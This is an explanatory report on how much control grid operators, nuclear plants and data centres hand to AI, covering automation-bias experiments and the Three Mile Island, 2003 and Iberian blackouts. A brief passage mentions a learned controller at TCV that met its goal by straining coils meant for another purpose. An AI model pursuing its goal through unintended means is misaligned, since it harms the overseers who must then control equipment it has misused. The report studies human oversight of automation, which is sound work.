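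ERCOT also says it has deployed machine learning to detect anomalies in market prices, but its more detailed account describes that tool as still in development. Most of these anomalies come from faulty data entering the program that sets power plants' output every five minutes. ERCOT's current checks follow fixed rules and can miss an error for more than six months. Other uses, including advice from language models during emergencies, are only possibilities.

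PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has dropped several AI projects, some of which worked well in tests. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that a machine-learning model did exceptionally well at forecasting some of the power flows between PJM and its neighbours. Volunteers had built it alongside their regular jobs, and PJM ended the project because nobody was available to maintain it. Another program could show unusual patterns of demand as a storm crossed the region, but operators couldn't tell from the patterns what to do, so PJM dropped that too. A third searched maintenance tickets for new equipment about to go live. Each company's tickets needed different preparation, and PJM decided to keep relying on human judgement.

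PJM came closer to delegating an emergency decision after a windstorm in 2022. Facing 16 transmission outages, PJM ordered a utility, American Electric Power, to disconnect customers before the failures could spread. PJM's usual tools handle one possible failure and one overloaded line at a time, but this emergency involved ten possible failures and several overloads. Researchers then developed a method that calculates the least demand that must be disconnected to relieve all the overloads together, and uses machine learning to suggest alternative groups of customers to disconnect.

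An invented example shows the benefit of solving the overloads together. Suppose two lines each need 30 MW of relief. Disconnecting 1 MW in town A relieves the first line by 0.6 MW and the second by 0.1 MW, and disconnecting 1 MW in town B does the reverse. Disconnecting 1 MW in town C relieves each line by 0.5 MW. An operator who deals with each line separately would disconnect 100 MW, half in A and half in B, while 60 MW in C would be enough for both lines. Walter and colleagues report that the real method passed its tests. PJM staff still concluded in an internal discussion that an operator would have to verify each plan before PJM sent it out.

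*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a California Independent System Operator (CAISO) pilot of OATI Genie, a language-model assistant that helps check requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance. It looks for errors in new requests, identifies the parts of the grid they affect and recommends next steps, but operators make the final decision. Before answering a question, the software retrieves relevant records and procedures and gives them to the model, so the answer can cite them. CAISO planned to let users test the assistant by the end of 2025.

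Some operators also want AI to help with the studies needed to connect new power plants. In April 2025, Google and Tapestry, a grid-software project owned by Google's parent company, announced that they would build AI tools with the grid operator PJM to process connection requests faster. Engineers have more time to check AI's work on such a study than they would in a control room.

Other grid bodies describe similar uses. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations covers demand forecasting, and PJM has tested a chatbot that searches its manuals and market rules. ISON (2024), an international network of system operators, describes language-model assistants for staff, but research on automated decision support was still at the scoping stage.

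Some battery owners have handed more control to software than grid operators have. Tesla's Autobidder forecasts prices, places bids in the electricity market and controls when a battery charges, without a person approving each trade. The grid operator still decides which bids to accept. An error at one battery is also a smaller problem for the grid than an error at a dispatch centre, unless the same error affects many batteries at once.

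The boldest claims of autonomy come from China. China Southern Grid introduced its large AI model, Da Watt, in 2023, and State Grid, which runs most of the country's network, followed with Guangming in December 2024. A claim that such models support dispatch could mean that they answer a dispatcher's question, draft a switching order or carry it out, so it is hard to judge how much authority they have. The best evidence would be a log of commands sent without human approval. Automatic repair of the grid, another common claim, doesn't need AI. Fixed-rule software can locate a damaged section, open the switches on either side and reconnect customers through a neighbouring line.

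### Documents at nuclear plants

During 2026, companies offered AI tools for nearly all 94 US nuclear reactors, and operators accepted them for most. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, citing IEEE Spectrum. The tools mainly deal with paperwork. Plants produce huge numbers of documents to prove compliance and record how they handled problems, and staff spend a lot of time searching them.

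The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one assistant for regulations and technical guidance and another for past operating experience. A third, for troubleshooting equipment, was still in development. Early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that NIVA combines models trained on public regulatory documents with the industry's own records, including procedures for correcting equipment faults.

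NIVA searches by meaning as well as by keyword. Search engines of this type usually turn the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, $q$ and $d$, and rank the passages by a measure such as

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The score is high when the two lists point in the same direction. Training gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings, so a search for "valve stuck open" can find a report that says "relief valve failed to reseat". An engineer can read that report and judge whether it applies. A relevant report that the search missed is much harder to notice, so the engineer could conclude that a fault has never happened before when it has.

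Another supplier, Nuclearn, claims more than 65 American partners. The numbers of partners and offers show that the industry is interested, but not how often staff use the tools or whether the plants run better. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, doesn't expect AI to make operating decisions at plants even in the long term. His statement is more believable because it limits the market for his own product, but it is also what cautious customers would want to hear.

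Blue Wave AI Labs worked with Constellation and Southern Nuclear to develop a tool that uses reactor data to forecast thermal limits in boiling water reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. These limits keep the fuel from overheating. If engineers can't predict how close the core will come to them, they have to leave a larger margin, which can mean using more fuel or producing less power. The forecast helps engineers plan, but the protection system still shuts down the reactor at fixed thresholds.

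AI can also prepare documents for new reactors. In a US Department of Energy test, it turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, which usually takes a team four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Experts still have to check the application, which would take 52 hours at 15 minutes a page, so the time saved would be large but less than those figures suggest.

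### A learned controller on a small reactor

Researchers have let a learned controller adjust the power of a real fission reactor, PUR-1, which Purdue University in Indiana uses for training and research. PUR-1 produces about 10 kilowatts of heat. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts, or about 300,000 times as much.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the test, which also involved the University of Illinois. The team first adjusted PUR-1's power remotely with an automatic control loop, then made the loop more autonomous with a model based on reinforcement learning. The model simulates physical processes inside the reactor, according to Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026). PUR-1's own safety systems kept full control throughout.

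Those local systems matter because a remote command takes time to arrive. While a reactor's power $P$ is rising steadily, it follows

$$P(t) = P_0\,e^{t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the reactor period. With a period of 30 seconds, power rises by about 3% during a one-second delay, which a distant controller can correct. With a period of one second, it would nearly triple before the correction arrived, so equipment at the reactor has to stop the rise.

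PUR-1 is also easier to control than a power reactor in some ways. It makes so little heat that a change in power barely warms the fuel and water, while in a power reactor the temperature change alters the chain reaction. After a shutdown, it has much less decay heat to remove. The test is good evidence that the control link and the software can work together, but weak evidence about how a learned controller would handle a full-sized plant.

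### PROMETHEUS

PROMETHEUS is the most ambitious American plan for AI in nuclear power. According to POWER, John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, told Congress in January 2026 that the plan would demonstrate an autonomous reactor "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention". He said the approach could make projects up to five times faster.

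Idaho National Laboratory's later description, *Prometheus*, gives AI less authority. The part of the project called "autonomous operations" would monitor a reactor, detect anomalies and recommend actions "while maintaining human oversight". A system in that role would not move control rods or open valves, so it would be at the second level of delegation, below the controller already tested on PUR-1. The laboratory may still plan to let AI run a reactor later, but its published description doesn't specify which commands AI could give or what would limit them.

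The phrases used to promote the project also leave unclear how closely people would supervise the AI. Rian Bahran, a senior official for reactors at the Department of Energy, described AI design tools that would work "with minimal human intervention", then added, "But of course, with humans in the loop", according to 404 Media. "In the loop" could mean that a person approves every step or checks a finished design once.

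The PROMETHEUS team has so far built and validated a software prototype and aims to have a production version in use by March 2027. The laboratory calls this technology "super intelligence" but says people commonly call it artificial intelligence, so the name doesn't indicate a more capable system.

The team plans to check its digital twins against data from two small reactors on the laboratory's site. One is NRAD, a 300-kilowatt research reactor built in 1977. The other, MARVEL, should produce 85 kilowatts of electricity, enough for about 70 average American homes, but Idaho National Laboratory said in February 2026 that it was not yet operational. POWER expected MARVEL to connect to a small local grid by late 2027 or early 2028. A project review that Abou Jaoude (2026) presented in March includes target dates as late as mid-2029.

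Abou Jaoude's review also suggests that AI might first use MARVEL by training on more than 200 engineering analyses and over 1,000 drawings. Documents are the easiest place to start, as at the commercial plants. The review lists cybersecure remote operation separately.

### Data-centre cooling

Years earlier, Google gave AI direct control of equipment in its data centres' cooling systems, which use pumps, chillers and cooling towers. In 2016, Google and DeepMind reported that a neural network had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. At that stage, the network recommended settings for staff to apply.

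The saving for a whole data centre was much smaller, because the computers use most of the energy. Engineers measure the rest with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total energy}}{\text{energy used by the computers}}$$

Google said the 40% reduction in cooling energy amounted to a 15% reduction in overhead, the part of PUE above 1. At a PUE of 1.12, about Google's average at the time, that would reduce a data center's total energy use by $0.15 \times 0.12 / 1.12$, or 1.6%. This is still a lot of energy for a large company, and saving it doesn't require new cooling equipment.

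Staff found that acting on the recommendations took too much effort. In 2018, Google let the system apply them itself. Gamble and Gao describe how it worked in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018):

1. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and conditions such as temperature.
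3. The system chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety limits.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the settings against a separate set of limits before applying them.

In simplified form, the third step is

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}} \hat{E}(s,a)$$

where $s$ is the present state of the cooling system, $\hat{E}$ is the predicted energy use, and $A_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of actions that meet the limits. The system also estimated its own uncertainty and rejected actions in which it had little confidence. Operators could switch it off at any time, and conventional rules would then take over. They had also set its limits more narrowly than the equipment required, giving up some savings for safety.

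When the AI took direct control, the energy used for each unit of cooling fell by about 12%. After nine months, the saving had grown to about 30% as the AI gathered more data. These figures are relative to past performance, so other changes at the sites could have contributed. The 2016 trial gave stronger evidence because energy use rose again when the AI was off.

Later trials outside Google's data centres saved less. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites, in tests with the equipment company Trane. Meta reported in 2024 that a learned controller in a pilot had reduced the energy used by cooling fans by 20% and water use by 4%. These figures don't show which controller is best, because the buildings, equipment and baselines differed.

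Cooling is an unusually good task to delegate. Temperatures usually change slowly enough that a decision every five minutes is sufficient, and conventional controls can take over if the AI fails. The company that chooses the controller also owns the equipment and would bear most of the loss if its computers overheated, whereas a grid operator can't limit the effects of a mistake to its own buildings.

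The table sorts the main cases by how much authority the AI has. For systems that don't yet operate, it gives the intended authority.

| Who | Task | Kind of AI | Authority | Status and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas grid operator | Forecast battery charge and flexible demand | Several learned models | Informs | Deployed by August 2025 | ERCOT |
| Texas grid operator | Find causes of price anomalies | Statistical tests and learned models | Informs | In development, August 2025 | ERCOT |
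| PJM | Search manuals and market rules | Language-model chatbot | Informs | Piloted by 2024 | Walter and colleagues |
| US nuclear plants | Search regulations and operating records | Language models and learned search | Informs | Available to the whole fleet, August 2026 | World Nuclear News |
| California grid operator | Check maintenance requests | Language-model agents | Recommends | Pilot, 2025 | Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan |
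| PJM | Choose customers to disconnect | Optimisation and machine learning | Recommends | Tested, not in use by 2024 | Walter and colleagues |
| Idaho National Laboratory (PROMETHEUS) | Monitor a reactor and suggest actions | AI platform and digital twins | Recommends | Prototype; production version due March 2027 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Idaho National Laboratory, Purdue and Illinois | Adjust the power of PUR-1 | Reinforcement learning | Acts within limits | Demonstrated, announced July 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |
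| Google | Cool data centres | Neural networks | Acts within limits | Deployed, 2018 | Gamble and Gao |
| Google and Trane | Cool two commercial sites | Reinforcement learning | Acts within limits | Live trials, reported 2022 | Luo and colleagues |

None of these systems sets its own goals and limits. Each system with direct control runs a single battery, cooling plant or small reactor, rather than a whole grid or a commercial nuclear plant.

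### Rising demand and retiring staff

One reason to expect more delegation is that data centres and electric vehicles are changing when and where people use power, while wind and solar make supply more variable. ERCOT says one of its detailed calculations for keeping the grid within limits takes so long that staff have to restrict the number of real-time studies. It hopes machine learning will allow more.

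The changes that make grid operators want AI also make it harder to train, because old records become less useful for predicting demand. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4%. Walter and colleagues use this drop to explain how a learned model can get worse when conditions change, and they warn that a gradual decline is harder to notice than a sudden one. A grid operator that replaces experienced forecasters with a model would still need people who can tell when its forecasts are no longer reliable.

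Nuclear plants also have a staffing problem. The US Department of Energy projects that the industry will need more than 375,000 skilled workers by 2050. Richard Vilim, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory, has worked on a monitoring tool that could take over some lower-level tasks, so that a plant wouldn't have to replace everyone who retires. The tool was not yet in use at any commercial plant, according to Slashdot's summary of a press report. Vilim also expects utilities to monitor several nuclear plants from one place, as owners of gas-fired plants already do. This can reduce staff at each site even if no AI makes decisions.

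The pressure is strongest for very small reactors. If a plant pays $n$ people an average of $w$ a year, and its capacity is $P$ megawatts, the staff cost per megawatt-hour is

$$c = \frac{n\,w}{8{,}760\,P\,f}$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and $f$ is the share of its maximum output that the plant produces. Keeping two operators on duty day and night takes about ten people, after allowing for shifts, holidays and training. At an assumed cost of $200,000 each, they cost $2 million a year. With $f$ at 0.9, this adds about 25 cents per megawatt-hour at a 1,000 MW plant and about $51 at a 5 MW plant. A microreactor with a full crew would therefore struggle to compete unless its customers had no cheaper source of power.

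Running a reactor with fewer staff doesn't require machine-learned control. Gizmodo describes a University of Michigan method that automatically adjusts a microreactor's output using physics equations. Owners of remote reactors need equipment that can run safely without constant attention, and this may be easier to demonstrate with equations an engineer can inspect.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government is adding funding and setting targets. The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. For nuclear power, the Department of Energy wants AI to at least double the speed of projects and cut operating costs by more than half.

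In March 2026, the department invited applications for $293 million in funding, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026). In July, it selected 278 projects, 168 led by universities and 87 by national laboratories, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. PROMETHEUS received the largest award, $60 million over three years. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) notes that Congress still has to provide the money. A second round in October included 12 more of the larger, three-year awards, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA publishes 2026 World Fusion Outlook* (2026).

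Companies have promised PROMETHEUS more than $200 million, but only a little over $30 million is cash for research. The rest includes computers, software, data and other support. Members that contribute at least $10 million in cash and other resources get a seat on the board of the consortium that shapes the project's priorities. The project's partners include NVIDIA and Microsoft, which sell AI technology and need electricity for AI data centres. NVIDIA has also invested in Atomic Canyon, another partner. These companies have useful expertise but also a commercial interest in finding more work for AI.

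The project has one good safeguard against exaggerated claims. Idaho National Laboratory promises to measure each advantage against a baseline recorded before anyone used AI for the task, and to publish the data and test methods so others can repeat the comparison. PJM's experience suggests the comparison should also count the staff who maintain the model and check its output.

The cost target could eventually lead plants to use AI for more than paperwork. If paperwork accounted for 20% of a plant's operating costs and AI halved that cost, the plant would save 10%, far short of the government's goal. Most of the remaining savings would have to come from maintenance, fuel, security and the people who run the reactor.

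## Whether human operators can be dispensed with

On the wage assumptions above, keeping two operators on duty day and night adds about $51 to the cost of every megawatt-hour from a 5 MW reactor, so the owner has a financial reason to run the reactor without them. A better argument for doing so is that people make mistakes, and a good machine that has to wait for a person's approval may do worse than it would alone.

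### The case for an empty control room

Suppose a machine proposes every action and a person has to approve it. The machine is wrong in a fraction $e$ of cases. The person catches a fraction $c$ of those errors, but also overrules a fraction $r$ of the good proposals and does something worse instead. The share of actions that turn out wrong is then

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,r$$

Suppose a machine's proposals are wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, and the person approving them catches a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones but overrules a fraction $r$ of the good ones. Approval then reduces errors only if $c\,e > (1-e)\,r$. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time and the person catches half of its errors, approval helps only if the person wrongly overrules fewer than about 5.6% of good proposals. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the person still catches half of its errors, that limit falls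 to 0.05%, or one good proposal in 2,000. As the machine improves, the person has to overrule good proposals less often for approval to remain useful. Approval also takes time, which causes errors when events move faster than people can respond and correct commands arrive too late.

Experiments outside the energy industry give this argument some support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. It tended to outperform people alone when they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. But some of the tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, have little in common with running a power plant.

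Engineers have long considered human operators unreliable and inefficient and tried to remove them from the system, as Bainbridge (1983) describes in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the best-known critic of this approach, but she accepts part of the case for it. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the plant should not be built.

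### What people can add

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that a wrong action by the machine does 100 times as much harm as wrongly overruling a good proposal. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the person could overrule up to 5% of good proposals, instead of 0.05%, before doing more harm than good. So the case for removing the operator is much stronger for data-centre cooling, where most mistakes are minor and reversible, than for a decision that could black out a region.

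The formula also uses a single number for $e$, although a learned controller may be wrong far more often in situations outside its training data. People are supposed to be most useful in those situations. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes grid operators who make most real-time decisions from experience, rules and manuals, and argues that AI, though fast, lacks the robustness the work requires. But it also cites the Texas outages of early 2021 as evidence that rare events are very hard for people too. In an unfamiliar emergency, a person may still do better by reasoning from how the equipment works, but that depends on the person and the time available to think.

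People can also notice that the goal itself is wrong, as physicists did when the network at TCV strained coils meant for another purpose. But they objected after the experiment, when they had time to study how the network had achieved its result. This is a good reason to have engineers review a controller's behaviour, but a weaker reason to have someone approve each command.

Finally, a person can answer for a decision, lose a licence over it and explain it to the public. Bainbridge expected people to keep a substantial role partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Accountability and public acceptance are reasons to put a person in charge, but that person makes the plant safer only if they can change what happens.

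All of these replies assume an operator who is alert, practised and well informed, and automation makes it harder to be any of those.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers who try to eliminate the human operator still need one for the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge examines what each part of that job requires and finds that automation has removed the means of doing it.

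Taking over control requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot and make the output swing around its target. An experienced operator who has only watched the plant for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over because something is wrong, which calls for more skill than routine operation.

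Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on what they had learned as manual operators, and that later generations would lack that experience. A control room that hands routine decisions to AI could work well for a decade and then have trouble replacing operators who retire.

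Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time.

Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where little happens. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, which leaves the question of who will notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

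Bainbridge's argument about checking applies most directly to AI. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator can't verify them as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting its decisions. She calls this "an impossible task". Where people have to follow the details, she suggests, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. People can't follow a neural network that sets 19 voltages 10,000 times a second.

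Automatic control can hide a fault. For example, a controller may keep the level steady in a slowly leaking tank by adding more and more water, so the level gauge will look normal until the supply valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to monitor for unusual behaviour and to fail in an obvious way. Her last irony is that the most successful automated plants may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise.

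The paper's argument is based on the studies and plant experience of its time, and the paper includes few measurements. Later experiments tested parts of the argument.

### Experiments on monitoring and advice

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, varied how much control they kept, and then made the system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control they had kept strongly affected their understanding. Poorer understanding probably resulted from the change from active work to passive watching.

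Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a simulated control task, dividing the work between person and computer in various ways. While everything worked, people benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen actions, but after a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Performance was also worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone, which casts doubt on the hope that the two will naturally complement each other.

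The experiments that most closely resemble control-room work use a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. It has five subsystems, including oxygen and temperature, and normally runs itself. When a fault appears, the participant has to identify the cause, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, so researchers can tell whether the participant checked a diagnosis or just accepted it.

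In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues in which participants diagnosed faults with the help of a computer. When the computer's diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the readings that would have shown the error, although two to four readings are enough to check most faults. Participants who had seen the computer aid fail during training were more likely to check its diagnoses.

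Manzey and colleagues then assigned 56 engineering students to manual control or one of three kinds of aid. One aid gave a diagnosis, another added a list of recommended actions, and the most automated one also carried out the actions once the participant agreed. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. But students who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control, and students using any of the three tended to accept a diagnosis without checking it properly. Restricting AI to advice may therefore preserve manual skill, but it may not make people check the advice.

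A second experiment found that one failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of good service. Some participants went wrong because they didn't check, some because they discounted contradictory readings, and some because they looked at the right readings without taking them in. The last error is a problem for accident investigators, because a computer log can show that an operator opened the right screen but not that the operator understood it.

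Experienced people have the same trouble. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, pilots made better decisions with correct computer advice about ice on the aircraft than with no advice, and worse decisions with wrong advice. Wrong advice did more harm when the computer recommended an action than when it only described the ice. However, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that participants checked more carefully when an aid would act unless they vetoed it. The deadline may have kept them involved, but that group also worked under different time pressure.

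Trials of AI advice in real grid or nuclear control rooms are hard to find, and the nearest evidence again comes from pilots. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares four groups of eight pilots choosing an airport for a diverted flight. In one scenario, the AI favoured Hanover, but a careful pilot would have considered the traffic before agreeing. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

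| Support | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| AI recommendation | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous AI support without a recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The mistake was six times as common with a recommendation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39 times. The effect could be negligible or very large, and only a larger trial could determine which.

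*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) is closer to the energy industry, because its participants worked in a simulated control room with an AI system that advised them on alarms and procedures. Those who followed the AI's recommendations more closely also understood the situation better. This correlation can't show which caused which, since attentive operators may simply recognise good advice. It also doesn't show how they would respond to bad advice.

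### Supervision in name only

To apply these results to the formula, suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of cases and a supervisor wrongly overrules 0.5% of its good proposals. A supervisor who catches 90% of the machine's errors reduces the overall error rate to about 0.6%. If the supervisor instead follows 75% of the wrong proposals, as participants did in the worse of the two earlier studies, the rate rises to about 1.25%. An operator who did the job by hand, stayed in practice and was wrong 1.2% of the time would do slightly better than the machine with this second supervisor, but worse than the machine alone, which is wrong 1% of the time.

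The figures are invented to illustrate a real mechanism. The supervisor misses the machine's errors because they have stopped looking, and adds new errors because people who seldom intervene do it badly. The arrangement also looks safer than it is, so engineers who count on the supervisor to catch 90% of errors may leave out an automatic limit they would have required in an unattended plant, and managers may run the equipment closer to its limits.

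The more reliable an AI system is, the less practice its supervisor gets at catching errors. If one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong, an operator who sees 20 per shift and works 200 shifts a year will meet a wrong one about every two and a half years, and careful checking in between would find no errors.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes in an AI system's output to see whether people notice. In one example, military operators have to find the errors by comparing an AI's threat analysis with other data, and their commanders then judge whether the time saved is worth the risk. A grid operator could run a similar drill on a simulator, with errors planted in an AI's switching advice. This would measure $c$, which determines whether the supervisor is worth having and which almost nobody currently knows.

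Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the rate of computer failure would make operators stop trusting the computer. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the machine. The finding that people check more after seeing an aid fail in training suggests a compromise of planting errors in the simulator and telling operators to expect some. That would maintain the skill of checking, though simulator results might overstate how well people check on an ordinary night shift.

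To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge also suggests letting them run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or on a simulator where that isn't practical. She adds that a simulator can't reproduce unknown faults, so training should teach general strategies for working out what is wrong.

### Three Mile Island

These problems combined in the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed, while cooling water escaped.

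Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident and began replacing the lost water. The operators' training had stressed the danger of overfilling the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure. When they saw its water level rising, they concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency flow. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

Of the accidents, this one best supports the argument that operators can be dispensed with, because the core would probably have survived if they had left the pumps alone. The presidential commission reached much the same judgement about the equipment, but it also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. Also, no automatic device closed the backup valve that could stop the leak. Operators closed it after more than two hours, at the suggestion of a newly arrived supervisor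 who had not taken part in the earlier diagnosis. The accident supports making safety systems hard to override and giving someone with a fresh view of the evidence the chance to question a diagnosis.

### The North American blackout of 2003

Operators in Ohio made the opposite mistake on 14 August 2003 by failing to act. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electric utility, stopped working, and the control-room operators didn't realise it. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators saw no alarms on their own system and didn't recognise how serious the situation was.

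A fourth major line disconnected just before 4:06. Within minutes, the failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. The joint US–Canadian task force concluded in 2004 that disconnecting customers using about 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the larger blackout.

The operators had enough time to react, nearly two hours, but they lacked a reliable warning and had come to assume that no warning meant no problem, just as Bainbridge had feared. The program that failed them compared readings with limits, and a program that replaced them might do roughly the same. The blackout is good evidence that supervisors need a source of information that doesn't depend on the system they supervise, but it gives little support for relying on either people or machines alone.

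### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The official inquiry, whose 49 members came from grid operators and regulators, found no single cause (ENTSO-E, 2026). People and automatic equipment both contributed to the blackout, and both limited the damage.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering any energy on balance. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. Under Spanish rules at the time, wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion $k$ to the useful power $P$ they produced:

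$$Q = kP$$

This rule doesn't include voltage. A plant that absorbs 20 units at an output of 100 MW absorbs only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. A slightly different rule, such as $Q = K(V - V_{\text{target}})$, would make the plant absorb more as the voltage $V$ rose, and it also needs no machine learning.

Around midday, the power on the European grid began to swing back and forth. Operators in France and Spain damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was temporarily low. These are large coils that absorb reactive power, and Spain switched them by hand.

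Voltages began to rise at 12:32:00. The first large group of generators disconnected 57 seconds later. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next group disconnected. The last link to France failed at 12:33:24. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides, says about 58% of shunt-reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. The operators couldn't connect the rest by hand in time.

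| Action | Who or what acted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Damping the swings | People | Swings subsided, but voltage rose |
| Switching shunt reactors | People | Helped until 12:32, then too slow |
| Absorbing reactive power in fixed proportion | Equipment at wind and solar plants | Voltage rose as their output fell |
| Disconnecting generators at high voltage | Protection equipment | Drove the cascade |
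| Disconnecting customers | Automatic emergency plan | Worked correctly but couldn't stop the collapse |
| Separating Spain from France | Protection equipment | Kept the rest of Europe supplied |
| Restoring the grid | People, with automatic equipment | Spanish transmission grid restored by about 4 a.m. |

The emergency plan failed because its designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Disconnecting customers helps in a shortage, but it also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The automatic separation from France, however, worked promptly and safely, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

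The inquiry recommends automatic control of shunt reactors, because no operator could have made and carried out the necessary switching decisions in under a minute. A voltage threshold and a motorised switch would be enough, so this supports fixed rules rather than AI. The inquiry also found that some generators disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, because of how people had set their protection equipment. Removing operators from a control room doesn't remove human error from the grid, since engineers also make mistakes, and their settings may stay in place for years before an emergency exposes them. Bainbridge makes the same point about designers.

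People also had the slower task of preparing the grid for trouble. Gouverneur's conference presentation *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* shows the first significant voltage variations at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. Sara Aagesen, the Spanish minister responsible for energy, said that earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025). But pv magazine reports that operators couldn't see in real time how much reactive power generators were absorbing compared with what the grid needed. Either an AI tool that estimated this gap and warned of it or ordinary meters and a display might have helped.

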